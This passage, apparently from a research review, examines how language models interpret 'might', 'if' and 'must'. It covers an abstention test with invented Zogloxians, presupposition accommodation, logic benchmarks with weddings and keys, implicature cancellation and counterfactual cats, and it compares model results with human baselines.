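The third technique combined the instruction with chain of thought, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. The prompt added the line "Let's think step by step". On the 100 SQuAD questions, every model did better with this combination than with the instruction alone, but on the texts that called for abstention, GPT-4 and LLaMA 2 improved and Mixtral got worse. GPT-3.5's results on those texts are unclear because the researchers list the same version, turbo-0613, among both the models that improved and those that got worse. Presumably one of the two entries was meant to be the other version.

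The 2023 test suggests why reasoning aloud helped so unevenly. When Basmov and colleagues added chain of thought to ChatGPT, the model chose "neutral" more often, whether or not that was correct. Its scores rose on sentences with "allegedly" and similar words, and fell on almost all the sets where the inference did follow. When they read a sample of the explanations, they found that about half of the correct decisions followed a wrong one. This suggests that ChatGPT often did not reach its answer by working out what the sentence meant.

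None of the three techniques brought the models to a perfect score. With each one, the models still did clearly worse on modals and conditionals than on affirmative and negated texts, and stored knowledge still affected them most on the former. The differences between the supported, imaginary and contradicting items shrank somewhat, especially for the version of GPT-4 that Basmov and colleagues used.

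## Was declining to answer right, and do newer models do better?

Basmov and colleagues counted "women's rights" as a wrong answer to "What did the Zogloxians fight for?" when the text said only that the Zogloxians might have fought for women's rights. It isn't obvious that they should have. The question presupposes that the Zogloxians fought for something, so the person asking seems to know that already. The text names only one cause they may have fought for, so a helpful reader could offer women's rights as the best available answer.

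Linguists call the first step accommodation, in which hearers add what a speaker takes for granted to their own picture of the situation. Sieker, Lachenmaier and Zarrieß (2025) give an example in *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High*. If a stranger mentions having to take a dog to the vet, most people accept that the stranger has a dog, but they are less ready to accept a penguin. A people that fought for something is much more like the dog, so hearers are likely to accept that it existed.

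The answer format also discouraged hedging. A careful person might reply "possibly women's rights", but the models could only copy words from the text or write "None". A model could have kept the hedge by copying "might have fought for women's rights", but the prompts asked for the shortest possible answer, and the longer phrase would also have scored zero.

The prompts for LLaMA 2 and Mixtral also asked for the words that "best" answer the question, which sounds like a request for the most likely candidate. The GPT prompts had no such phrase, and asked for "None" if no single stretch of text could answer the question. This may partly explain why LLaMA 2 and Mixtral did so badly on "unlikely".

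### Which errors the objection excuses

Suppose a reader grants that the Zogloxians fought for something. What should that reader make of each text?

| Text | What the reader should conclude | Is "women's rights" a reasonable answer? |
|---|---|---|
| They might have fought for women's rights. | Women's rights is a possible cause, and the only one named. | Yes, as a guess |
| If they were part of a progressive society, they would have fought for women's rights. | This depends on how the reader takes "were". | Perhaps |
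| If they had fought for women's rights, their society might have become more equal. | They probably fought for something else. | No |
| It is unlikely that they fought for women's rights. | They probably fought for something else. | No |
| They did not fight for women's rights. | They fought for something else. | No |

The objection seriously weakens the results for modal verbs. It also somewhat weakens those for would-clauses, because of how Basmov and colleagues worded their example. "If they were part of a progressive society" can leave open whether they were, just as "If he left at six, he would have arrived by now" leaves open when he left. On that reading, the Zogloxians may well have fought. "If they had been part of a progressive society" would have made this reading much harder to get.

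A charitable reading of the question can't explain why all five models scored far lower on if-clauses than on affirmative texts. "If they had fought for women's rights" suggests that they did not, so a reader who accepts that they fought for something has even less reason to answer "women's rights". The charitable reading could explain why modal verbs were harder still.

Accepting the question's presupposition could also explain some of the success with negation. A reader who accepts it and then learns that the Zogloxians did not fight for women's rights has no possible answer left, so they write "None". We would therefore expect part of the gap between "not" and "might" even from a cooperative reader who understands both words, which makes the gap weaker evidence of trouble with possible worlds than it seems.

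### Why dropping "might" can still do harm

Accommodation makes sense when the person asking knows something about the subject, but in many text-grounded tasks the question doesn't come from such a person. Suppose a company uses a model to build a database of political movements, and a program attaches the question "What did they fight for?" to every document in the archive. The question is the same whether or not a movement fought for anything, so its presupposition carries no information. If a document says that a movement might have fought for women's rights and the model drops the "might", the database will list women's rights as the movement's cause, and its users won't be able to tell that the source was uncertain.

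For this kind of work, Basmov and colleagues were right to want the models to abstain. An entry for "possibly women's rights" would make the database even better, but the models aren't to blame for its absence, because the test's format didn't offer that option.

A stricter instruction partly answers the objection. One wording that Basmov and colleagues tried later told the model to answer "based on the text only!" Taken literally, this also rules out using information from the question, yet the models still struggled with modals and conditionals. However, a model could have applied the instruction only to stored facts and still relied on the question.

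The researchers' 2023 test with "allegedly" is better evidence because the task doesn't presuppose that Mike worked all night, and "neutral" was one of the choices. ChatGPT and the later version of GPT-4 still usually chose something else, so models of that generation did get hedged statements wrong even when the question's wording couldn't explain the error.

### Do models take questions at their word?

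Sieker and colleagues tested this directly by writing 1,104 questions in German that each wrongly assumed a leading politician had been active at another party's conference. One asked whether the right-wing AfD resented a language course that its co-leader Tino Chrupalla had held at the conference of the centre-right CDU. There was no such course, but Meta's Llama 3 8B replied that the AfD had taken it badly and that some members had criticised it as cooperation with a party they reject.

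The researchers put each question to three models three times and sorted the answers by hand:

| Model | Rejected the false assumption | Accepted it | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84% | 10% | 6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 16% | 50% | 34% |
| Mistral 7B | 2% | 92% | 6% |

(Sieker and colleagues also give Llama's rejection rate as 50%, but this looks like a slip, since their breakdown adds up to 100% only with the lower figure.)

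GPT-4o accepted false assumptions more often when they were plausible. It accepted 18% when the politician had supposedly done something ordinary, such as giving a speech, but only 2% when the activity was something like karaoke. The dog and penguin examples showed the same pattern. It is also plausible that an unknown people fought for something, and the models had no stored facts that could contradict this assumption, so they were likely to accept it. A model could therefore have interpreted "might" correctly and still have answered "women's rights".

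The parallel isn't exact. Sieker and colleagues tested seven kinds of wording that trigger presuppositions, including verbs such as "regret" and "stop", but they used only yes-or-no questions, none beginning with "what". The assumptions in those questions were also false, whereas the assumption about the Zogloxians is only unsupported.

They had no human participants either, but they chose assumptions so blatantly false that people could be expected to reject them. People don't always notice a false assumption, though. For *Humanity's First Exam*, a test made up of questions that are easy for humans, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) had four people try each candidate question without looking anything up. One question was about an event that never happened, and three of the four answered with the name of a real treaty.

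### What fifty sentences can show

If a model abstains on 35 of the 50 modal texts about invented people, it scores 70, and the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 50) ≈ 0.13,

or 13 points in either direction. The fall from near-perfect scores on affirmative texts is big enough to survive this. The ranking of the five models on a single construction may not be. Nor do the 900 items amount to 900 separate pieces of evidence, since all of them come from the same 50 questions.

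All the texts are in English, where "might have fought" can mean either that perhaps they fought or that they had the chance but didn't. German has a separate form for each meaning ("könnten gekämpft haben" and "hätten kämpfen können"), so a German version might give quite different results for modals. The English scores don't show how much of the difficulty comes from the idea of possibility and how much from the ambiguity of "might have".

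The presupposition objection is stronger because the texts are only one sentence long. Anyone given a single sentence and a question about it will suspect that the sentence contains the answer, because it has no other reason to be there. A full page about the Zogloxians would not raise that suspicion.

The biggest gap is the lack of a human baseline. Nobody knows how many people would write "None" after reading that the Zogloxians might have fought for women's rights. A model that scores 60 has a serious problem if nearly everyone would, but reads about as well as the public if only 65% would. The 2023 test did include people, but it explicitly offered them the right answer. *Conditional and Modal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), which tests logical inference with words like "if" and "might", has a similar gap. It relies on expert judgements from the literature and leaves experiments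 with ordinary people to later work. Running the Zogloxian experiment on people would be cheap, and would do more to settle the objection than further argument about what a cooperative reader ought to say.

### Misunderstanding or a habit of answering?

Most of the models did better when asked in a follow-up question whether the text contained evidence for their answer. They may have understood the hypothetical texts all along, but answered out of habit and applied that understanding only when the follow-up gave them a chance to. If so, the habit is probably easier to correct with a prompt or some extra training than a failure to understand "if" would be.

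The improvement is weak evidence for this, since even a random check would have produced one. If a model wrongly answered 40 out of 100 hypothetical texts and then replied to the follow-up question by tossing a coin, half of its wrong answers would become "None", and its score would rise from 60 to 80 without any better understanding. On 100 affirmative texts that it had answered correctly, the same method would change about 50 answers to "None". The published averages don't count that loss, so they don't show whether the model's check was better than random.

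"Evidence" is also a loose word. Someone could reasonably say that "they might have fought for women's rights" is some evidence that they did, but a model that replies "yes" is marked wrong.

There is better evidence that at least some models have a general internal readiness to decline. In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) studied Qwen3-4B, a small model. They wrote pairs of questions that differ only in the part that gives a reason to decline. For example, "Who wrote the novel *Pride and Prejudice*?" has an answer, but the same question about *Starlight Reverie*, an invented novel, has none. Other pairs contrasted clear questions with ambiguous ones, or harmless requests with harmful ones.

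For each of these three reasons, the researchers recorded the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes a question, and averaged them over 64 pairs. They subtracted the average for the answerable questions from the average for the others and scaled the result to length 1. This gave them a direction **r**. They then changed the activations **x** at one layer of the model to

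**x**′ = **x** + *m***r**

while it was answering new questions. With a positive *m*, the model declined more often, even when it should have answered. With a negative *m*, it declined less often. The effects were clearest in the middle layers. A direction computed from one reason for declining also changed how often the model declined for the other reasons, so the three directions must have something in common.

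Whether Qwen3-4B declines therefore depends partly on a general tendency that the researchers could turn up or down. If the models of 2024 had a similar tendency and it favoured answering, they could have registered "might" and still written "women's rights". This support is only indirect, because Qwen3-4B is a different and much smaller model, and none of the three cases involved it declining because a supplied text didn't answer the question.

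### What is known about newer models

There is no known rerun of the Zogloxian test, or of a close variant, on models from 2025 or 2026, though someone may well have run one. Current models have improved greatly at almost everything else researchers measure, and they may have improved just as much at this.

A rerun would need a new invented group, because the Zogloxians have been on the web since 2024 and newer models may have seen them in training. It should also allow "possibly" as an answer and add a yes-or-no question that doesn't assume the group fought for anything, such as "Does the text say that they fought for women's rights?"

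A model that answers a question correctly once may not do so again, so it would be worth asking each question many times. In *Humanity's First Exam*, which is about this problem, Kelly and colleagues at Google tested 18 recent models on 544 questions and had each model answer every question six times. The questions form 136 families of four close variants, which differ, for instance, in the names used or the order of clauses.

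The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. The stricter measure is the chance that a model gets all four questions in a family right on four tries each, which takes sixteen correct answers. If a model answered a question correctly *c* times out of six, the chance that four tries picked at random from the six are all correct is

C(*c*, 4) / C(6, 4),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. The score for the family is the product of these chances for its four questions. A single slip is expensive. With three perfect questions and one that the model got right five times out of six, 23 of the 24 answers are correct, or 96%, but the family scores only 5/15, or 33%.

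On this measure the top five models averaged 86%, from 80.5% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The average would have been nearer 60% if their errors had been random, but it is higher because the errors cluster on certain questions.

Little of this concerns hypothetical statements. Only eight of the 544 questions test reasoning about causes and hypothetical situations, and another twelve test whether a model detects that something never happened or doesn't exist. Faulty perception of images caused 73% of the wrong answers, and the nine best models scored between 83% and 97% on the text-only families. Kelly and colleagues also kept only questions that at least one model had failed while they were writing the test, so the error rates are probably higher than for everyday questions.

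One kind of error does resemble the older ones. In 8% of the wrong answers, the model solved the familiar version of a puzzle and overlooked a changed detail, or accepted a false premise. These errors made up less than 1% of all answers, even though the questions were designed to trick models. Individual people working without calculators or other tools were right 91% of the time on the 136 original questions from which the families were developed.

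Gemini 4 Carbon's score on the strict measure also depended on reasoning effort, falling from 80.5% to 63.1% at the low setting. A company that runs a model at low effort to save money on thousands of documents may get much less consistent readings than it would expect from the headline scores.

### How often newer models guess

Another test, AA-Omniscience, comes closer to measuring abstention but involves no reading. It consists of hard factual questions on many topics and is run by Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models independently. When the test launched, even the best models gave right answers only slightly more often than wrong ones (Artificial Analysis, 2025).

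The firm reports what it calls a hallucination rate. This is the share of the questions a model failed to answer correctly on which it gave a wrong answer when it could have declined:

guessing rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + abstentions).

Suppose two models each answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly. A model with a guessing rate of 59% gives about 24 wrong answers and declines 16 times, while one with a rate of 4% gives one or two wrong answers and declines the rest. The rate doesn't measure how much a model knows, so a model that knows a lot but has a high rate can give fewer wrong answers in total than one that knows little and has a lower rate.

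Rates that high and that low both occur among current models. In October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put the rate at 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put it at 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI's models used to guess far more. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the rate had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra.

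These figures measure recall without a text, where a model should decline when it doesn't know the answer. In the Zogloxian test, it should decline when the text doesn't give the answer, regardless of what it knows. A model that guesses when it doesn't know an answer could still decline correctly when a text doesn't give one.

The guessing rates don't track the consistency scores either:

| Model | All sixteen answers right (Kelly and colleagues) | Guessing rate (Artificial Analysis) |
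|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 92% | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 87% | 55% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 81% | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 77% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 63% | 50% |

Five models are too few to establish a pattern, and a model's effort setting was not always the same in both tests. Still, the most consistent model in the table also guesses most, so a good score on one test is no reason to expect a good score on the other. Using either score to predict how a model will interpret "might" would be just as risky.

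## Can models tell what follows from "if", "might" and "must"?

Answers to the question about the Zogloxians are hard to judge because the question presupposes a fight. Tests of logical inference avoid this problem by giving a model premises and a conclusion and asking whether the conclusion follows.

Holliday, Mandelkern and Zhang ran a large test of this kind on 29 models in *Conditional and Modal Reasoning in Large Language Models*. One question was whether we can infer from the premises "If Mary was at the wedding, then Sue was at the wedding" and "Sue was not at the wedding" that Mary wasn't there. The model had to answer only "yes" or "no". All of the models are now old, so their scores don't show how well current models do. The patterns of error are still useful, partly because people make some of the same errors.

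### Weddings and flugels

For each pattern of inference, the researchers wrote one example by hand, had language models draft 19 more, and corrected the drafts. They also made 20 nonsense versions, such as "If the flugel was blimmed, then the flugel was zargled". Like the Zogloxians, flugels are invented, so models have no stored facts about them. Answers to the ordinary and nonsense versions correlated at 0.85, which suggests that the models responded mainly to the form of an argument. Wang and Shi, in *Logical forms complement probability in understanding language model (and human) performance*, also found that an argument's form and the probability of its wording both help to predict how models handle it.

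These are some of the patterns:

| Premises | Conclusion | Does it follow? |
|---|---|---|
| If Mary was there, Sue was. Mary was there. | Sue was there. | Yes (modus ponens) |
| If Mary was there, Sue was. Sue wasn't there. | Mary wasn't there. | Yes (modus tollens) |
| If Mary was there, Sue was. Sue was there. | Mary was there. | No |
| If Mary was there, Sue was. Mary wasn't there. | Sue wasn't there. | No |
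| Mary might not have been there. | It's not the case that Mary must have been there. | Yes |
| The keys must be upstairs or downstairs. | The keys must be upstairs, or they must be downstairs. | No |
| The keys might be upstairs, and they might be downstairs. | The keys might be both upstairs and downstairs. | No |

Guessing would score 50% on the eleven patterns whose status logicians don't dispute. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B did best with 89.5%, followed by a version of GPT-4 Turbo with 87.2%. Seven models scored 55% or less.

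Every model did better, by 0.2 to 21.5 points, when it reasoned step by step before answering. GPT-4 Turbo moved into first place with 91.5%. Adding solved examples to the prompt made no significant difference, probably because the examples were about "and" and "or".

The scores closely tracked general ability, correlating at 0.85 with MMLU (a test of knowledge in many subjects), 0.81 with users' ratings of chatbots, and 0.75 with a test of school mathematics. Newer models do much better on all three, so they would probably do better here too. But the correlations also suggest that much of what the test measured was not specific to "if" and "might".

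### Keys upstairs and keys downstairs

Almost all the models, including the best ones, accepted the two arguments about keys (the researchers tested the patterns with an envelope and other objects). To see why both arguments fail, suppose the evidence leaves two possible worlds open, one with the keys upstairs and one with them downstairs.

- "The keys must be upstairs or downstairs" is true, because they are in one place or the other in both worlds. "They must be upstairs" is false because of the second world, and "they must be downstairs" is false because of the first.
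- "The keys might be upstairs" and "the keys might be downstairs" are both true, because each has a world that makes it true. In neither world are the keys in both places.

Holliday and colleagues call these basic errors, and in logic they are. It is less clear that the argument about "might" separates models from people. The psychologists Philip Johnson-Laird and Marco Ragni argue in *Reasoning about possibilities* (2024) that people routinely merge two compatible possibilities into one. For example, if it's possible that it's sunny and possible that it's hot, people conclude that it's possible that it's sunny and hot. They don't do this with heads and tails, because a coin can't land both ways. The envelope in the test could be both upstairs and under a bed, so many people would probably have answered "yes" as well.

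People also reject inferences that logic allows. Johnson-Laird and Ragni report that participants who learned that Ana read *Don Quixote* would not conclude that she read *Don Quixote* or a newspaper, or both. The conclusion must be true if the premise is, but the premise doesn't mention a newspaper. In their theory, people accept a conclusion only if it stays within the possibilities that the premises raise.

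### Accepting "not must" and rejecting "might not"

Whether or not people share an error, a set of answers that cannot all be right is a problem. Holliday and colleagues found such a set by putting "must" into modus tollens. Both versions start from the premise that if Mary was at the wedding, Sue must have been there:

- **"Not must":** It's not the case that Sue must have been there. So Mary wasn't there.
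- **"Might not":** Sue might not have been there. So Mary wasn't there.

Several models accepted the "not must" version and rejected the "might not" version. They also accepted that "might not" implies "not must". Those three answers contradict each other:

1. Start with the premises of the "might not" version: if Mary was there, Sue must have been, and Sue might not have been.
2. "Sue might not have been there" implies that it's not the case that she must have been. The models agreed.
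3. That gives the premises of the "not must" version, from which the models concluded that Mary wasn't there.
4. So Mary's absence follows from the premises in step 1. The models said that it doesn't.

A consistent reasoner accepts both versions or neither. The philosophers whose judgements the researchers rely on reject both, and an example shows why. Suppose a dog, Fido, is either inside or in the garden, and you have no idea which. If he isn't inside, he must be in the garden. But it's not the case that he must be in the garden, since he might be inside. By modus tollens, you could conclude from these two statements that he is inside, but they don't establish where he is.

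The researchers suggest that the models overgeneralized. The "not must" version looks like ordinary modus tollens because its "not" is in the usual place, while the "might not" version doesn't. The researchers found the same inconsistency with arguments that start from "either Fido is inside or he must be in the garden". Leading models often gave inconsistent answers even when asked about all the steps in a single conversation, and the rate of inconsistency depended on the order of the questions.

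### A basketball puzzle

In 1985 the philosopher Vann McGee published an apparent counterexample to modus ponens, which looks like the safest inference there is. The researchers' version involves three basketball teams, one of which will win the championship. The Lakers are the favourites, the Warriors are close behind, and the Celtics have very little chance.

Some made-up odds show how the puzzle works. Let the Lakers have a 55% chance, the Warriors 40% and the Celtics 5%.

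1. If the Warriors lose, then if the Lakers lose too, the Celtics will win. This is certain, because no other team is left.
2. The Warriors will lose. This has a probability of 60%.
3. So if the Lakers lose, the Celtics will win.

The Lakers lose in 45% of cases, and the Celtics win in only 5%, so the probability of the conclusion is 5/45, or about 11%. In a valid argument with one certain premise, the conclusion must be at least as probable as the other premise. Here the other premise has a probability of 60%, and the conclusion only 11%.

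Logicians disagree about why the argument goes wrong. Some conclude that modus ponens fails when the consequent is itself a conditional. Others say that "if the Lakers lose" changes meaning between steps. In step 1, it applies only to worlds where the Warriors have already lost, while in step 3 it applies to every world. On this view, the argument would be valid if the set of worlds stayed the same.

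The puzzle disappears on the material reading of "if", where step 3 means only that the Lakers or the Celtics will win, which has a probability of 60%. But this reading doesn't justify the models' answers, because they mostly did not treat "if" this way elsewhere. For example, they rejected the inference from "if the match is struck, it will light" to "if the match is soaked in water and struck, it will light", even though the material reading allows it.

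Without step-by-step reasoning, the models that did best overall all accepted the basketball argument. Reasoning helped a lot, but most of them still accepted it surprisingly often. The dispute among logicians does little to excuse these answers, because the question was whether it follows that the conclusion is *likely*. The prompt gave the Celtics much lower odds than the Warriors, so the answer is no on any ordinary understanding of the question.

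### Reasoning modes and stated rules

The researchers' public data include results for OpenAI's o1, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, but their paper doesn't analyse them. More recently, *Same Formulas, Different Semantics* (Andrieu and Sileo, 2026) tested whether models can follow a stated set of rules for possibility and necessity.

What follows from "must" depends on which possible worlds are accessible, so "must *p*" entails *p* when "must" describes what somebody knows, but not when it describes what somebody believes.

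One of their problems starts from the premise that a signal is active and an alarm is sounding in the current world. The model must decide whether it follows that every accessible world has access to a world where both are true. This follows if accessibility always runs in both directions, because you can go back to where you started, but not if it can run one way, because there may be no way back. The model sees the problem once under each set of rules and scores only if it gets both answers right. A computer program had proved or refuted every conclusion in advance.

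Random guessing would get 25% of the 160 pairs right. A model that used only the rules, without the problem, could get 50%.

| Model | Both answers right |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, with reasoning | 88.1% |

The DeepSeek models scored far below chance because they usually gave the same answer under both sets of rules, which guarantees a zero. Claude's 65% is probably too low, because for more than a quarter of the pairs it gave at least one answer that the scoring program couldn't read. It got 90% of the remaining pairs right.

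The last row is the most important. Flash's score rose from almost nothing to 88% on the same prompts because Andrieu and Sileo switched on its reasoning mode. They didn't run the other models with reasoning on these 160 pairs, but reasoning also improved GPT-5.6 Luna's score on a broader set. So a low score without reasoning is weak evidence of what a model can do with it. However, the reasoning was not always sound and sometimes relied on a property of accessibility that the rules didn't include. The problems are also artificial, so success on them may not carry over to ordinary prose.

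The 2024 test left out "probably", which is common in ordinary prose. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) wrote 14,320 questions about it for *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*. For instance, "probably *p*" implies "might *p*", but "probably *p*" and "probably *q*" together don't imply "probably *p* and *q*". If two independent events each have a 60% chance, the chance of both is 36%.

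Ten of their thirteen patterns are valid, so a program that always answered "yes" would get about 77% on plainly worded questions if every pattern counted equally. To detect this, they calculated each model's accuracy separately for questions where the right answer is "yes" and questions where it is "no", and kept the lower score. A program that always answers "yes" then scores zero. Only 9 of 29 models beat chance on this measure, and most of the others tended to give the same answer whatever the question. Replacing a prefix with "not" (for example, "incorrect" with "not correct") changed accuracy by up to 64 points.

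Hasan and colleagues tested mostly open models and included only a few leading closed ones for reference, so their result doesn't show how the strongest systems perform. It does suggest that a habit of saying "yes" could explain some of the errors in the 2024 test, where the right answer to both arguments about keys was "no". The habit would not explain the inconsistent answers about Mary and Sue, because the models said "no" to one version and "yes" to the other.

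### Facts inside "if" sentences

A model could get every one of these inferences right and still misread hypothetical statements, because readers infer more from them than logically follows. For example, "If Theo hates sonnets, so does his wife" leaves open whether Theo hates sonnets, but readers will conclude that he has a wife. A model that treated everything after "if" as merely supposed would miss that he is married.

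Some formal theories instead predict only a weaker presupposition, that if Theo hates sonnets, he has a wife. Linguists call this mismatch the proviso problem, and they haven't solved it. Some think that hearers start with the weaker presupposition and strengthen it, because it would be odd for Theo's marriage to depend on his taste in poetry.

Azin, Dumitrescu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Theo Has a Wife?*, gave four small models sentences like this one. Two of them, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, agreed with people rather than with the formal theory on all 900 original sentence pairs. Then the researchers changed the key words. "If Nadia attends the conference, she'll never watch *Titanic* again" suggests that Nadia has seen *Titanic*, but is no evidence that she has seen *Star Wars*. The models often concluded that she had seen *Star Wars* anyway. After extra training on related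 sentences, all four got fewer than 4% of the altered "again" items right. They seem to have learned to answer "yes" when a word like "again" appears in a certain position, whichever film is named. All four are tiny by current standards, so the result is mainly a warning that models can agree with people by relying on superficial word patterns.

*Presupposition and Reasoning in Conditionals* (Azin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) is a larger comparison, with ratings from 120 people and four models, including GPT-5, on 90 sentences. For example, they rated from 0 to 7 how likely it is that Jack has a wetsuit, given "If Jack is a scuba diver, he'll bring his wetsuit", and that Sara has one, given "If Sara likes coffee, she'll bring her wetsuit". Being a scuba diver is a reason to own a wetsuit, but liking coffee is not.

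People gave clearly lower ratings when the "if" part was irrelevant, as it is for Sara. GPT-5 rated both sentences 6, and its ratings across all the sentences did not correlate significantly with people's. The much smaller Qwen2.5-7B came closest to people, but its correlation with their ratings was at most 0.38. GPT-5's written explanations scored higher than Qwen's when another model graded them against a checklist drawn from linguistic theory. GPT-5 met 63% of the criteria and Qwen met 39%.

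GPT-5 may not have been wrong about Sara. According to the theory behind the study, hearers consider whether the "if" part makes the presupposed fact more likely. If it does, they may take the fact to hold only on that condition; otherwise, they take it to be true regardless. Liking coffee doesn't make someone more likely to own a wetsuit, so a speaker who mentions Sara's wetsuit must assume that she has one. The theory therefore predicts higher ratings for sentences like Sara's. When the sentences came without background, GPT-5's ratings followed this pattern, averaging 6.5 for irrelevant "if" parts and 5.8 for relevant ones. People's ratings showed the opposite pattern. The instructions told them to trust the speaker, but they may still have been thinking about how few coffee drinkers own wetsuits.

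### Lawns, pizza and socks

Sometimes the whole consequent is a fact. "If you're hungry, there's pizza in the oven" normally means that there is pizza, whether or not you are hungry. Linguists call such sentences biscuit conditionals. People who hear "If you mow the lawn, I'll give you $50" infer that they won't get the money if they don't mow. Neither conclusion follows from "if" as logicians define it.

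Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested both kinds on 313 people and 25 models in Catalan, English, Italian and Spanish. In one story, Mary had promised Paul €50 if he mowed the lawn, but the lawn has not been mowed. When asked whether it was true, based on what Mary said, that Paul got €50, people gave the expected answer, "no", more than 88% of the time. In another story, John isn't hungry, and Mary says, "If John is hungry, there is pizza in the oven". When asked whether there was pizza, people gave the expected answer, "yes", only 57% of the time.

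Few models switched between readings of "if" as people do. Most fell into one of two groups. Twelve, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, kept to the literal meaning and drew neither conclusion. Eight others treated every "if" as "if and only if". Llama 3.3 gave the expected answer to 97% of the questions like the one about the lawn and 17% of those like the one about pizza.

The scoring treats the human reading as correct, which suits a study of conversation but is a poor guide to text-grounded work. Paul could have earned €50 by washing the car, so a model that doesn't conclude he got nothing is reading as a careful fact-checker should. With the pizza sentence, however, the literal reading loses information. Similarly, "If you have any questions, the office is open until five" means that the office is open until five whether or not the reader has questions, and a model that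 extracts opening hours needs to recognise this.

People also expect the two parts of a conditional to be connected. "If Mark is wearing socks, then his TV will be working" sounds wrong even if his TV always works. On the Stalnaker and Lewis accounts, the sentence is true whenever Mark is wearing socks and the TV works, so a conditional can be true on these accounts and still sound wrong.

*If Probable, Then Acceptable?* (Orth, Mondorf and Plank, 2026) compared ratings from two Llama 3.1 and two Qwen 2.5 models with human ratings that psychologists published in 2016. The 144 conditionals varied in how probable the consequent was given the antecedent, and in whether the antecedent supported it, counted against it or was irrelevant. Both factors affected people's ratings and most of the models' ratings, but the models combined them less consistently. Without examples in the prompt, Llama 70B's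 ratings depended on probability and relevance had no significant effect, while relevance did affect the smaller Llama 8B's ratings. On a scale from 0 to 100, people rated conditionals with a supporting antecedent 69 on average, compared with 66 for Qwen 72B and between 51 and 56 for the other three models.

### Taking back a hint

Many of the conclusions people draw from conditionals are implicatures, which a speaker suggests without stating and can take back. A speaker who says that the Zogloxians would have fought if they had been freer suggests that they never fought, but can cancel that suggestion by adding "and in fact they fought anyway".

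Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models*, tested this with 271 short passages and conversations. In one, Bo offers to help, and Aya replies, "I think Cai was looking for someone to buy drinks." That suggests that Bo could buy them. Aya then adds, "Though they must have gotten around to it by now." If *b* is the suggested belief, a model succeeds when both of these hold:

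- after the hint, P(*b*) > P(not *b*)
- after the cancellation, P(*b*) is lower than it was before

On short exchanges from earlier test collections, people managed this 90% of the time and the best model, Qwen 3 32B with reasoning, 76%. On excerpts from real telephone conversations, people managed it 72% of the time and the same model 40%. GPT-5.4 managed it only 32% of the time on those excerpts, but it was very good at keeping its answer when the next remark was irrelevant.

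GPT-5.4's low score may be partly due to how it was measured. The researchers could read Qwen's probabilities directly, but for OpenAI's models they asked each question ten times and counted the answers, so a small loss of confidence might not have changed any of the ten. There were also only 50 telephone excerpts. High scores may also be misleading. When a speaker says "some", hearers usually infer "not all", and two of the models got every item testing this inference right without seeing the speaker's sentence.

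### People drop "possible" too

The experiment closest to the Zogloxian test was done on people. Johnson-Laird and Ragni describe participants who learned that it was possible that Alex was in Erie, and that if Alex was there, Eddy was in Fremont. The participants then wrote down what followed, if anything. The right conclusion is that Eddy is possibly in Fremont, but participants left out the "possibly" in slightly more than half of their conclusions. The results were similar when participants knew where Alex was and the conditional was only possible.

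The paper's explanation is that people first picture only the case in which the possibility is true, with Alex in Erie and Eddy in Fremont. That picture looks the same as a picture of a fact, so only people who also picture Alex somewhere else remember to add "possibly". Some participants may also have left the word out because it seemed too obvious to repeat, which would make the error smaller than it looks.

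The annotators who judged "Mike allegedly worked all night" could choose "neutral", but the people reasoning about Alex and Eddy had to come up with the hedge themselves. The Zogloxian test didn't offer a hedge either, so people might score well below 100% on it.

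## Can models work out what would have happened?

Recognising "If cats were vegetarians" as a supposition and working out what would follow from it are separate abilities, and a model can have either without the other. A model that mistakes "would have fought" for a statement of fact, as models in 2024 often did, may still be good at tracing the consequences of a supposition when the prompt spells it out. Another model may recognise every supposition but be unable to work out the consequences, such as what vegetarian cats would eat.

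Li, Yu and Ettinger (2023), in *Counterfactual reasoning*, used the cat example to test five models that are now very old: OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3, Google's BERT, and two relatives of BERT, RoBERTa and MPNet. The researchers gave each model the supposition, followed by an unfinished sentence about what families would feed their cats, and checked whether it gave a higher probability to "cabbages" or to "fish".

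In 71% of more than 10,000 items of this kind, GPT-3 preferred the answer that fits the supposition. After a factual opening ("Because cats are carnivores"), it preferred that answer only 2.5% of the time. The other four models preferred it between 34% and 67% of the time after the supposition, where random choice would give 50%.

GPT-3's result may not show reasoning, because the word "vegetarians" makes "cabbages" more likely in almost any text. To test this, Li and colleagues kept the supposition but began the next sentence with "In reality", which makes "fish" correct again. GPT-3's preference for "cabbages" dropped from 71% to 28%. Among the other four models, the largest drop was nine percentage points and BERT's preference went up, so those models were mostly responding to the word "vegetarians".

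GPT-3 did some of this too. Another test replaced "cats" with "pets", so that knowledge about cats couldn't help. After "If the pets were vegetarians", a sentence starting with "In fact" should end in "fish", because the wording suggests that the pets aren't vegetarians. GPT-3 chose the equivalent of "fish" 48% of the time, compared with 32% after "Because the pets are vegetarians" and 74% with no opening sentence. The counterfactual doesn't guarantee "fish", but it is no evidence for cabbages, and the word "vegetarians" still pulled GPT-3 towards them.

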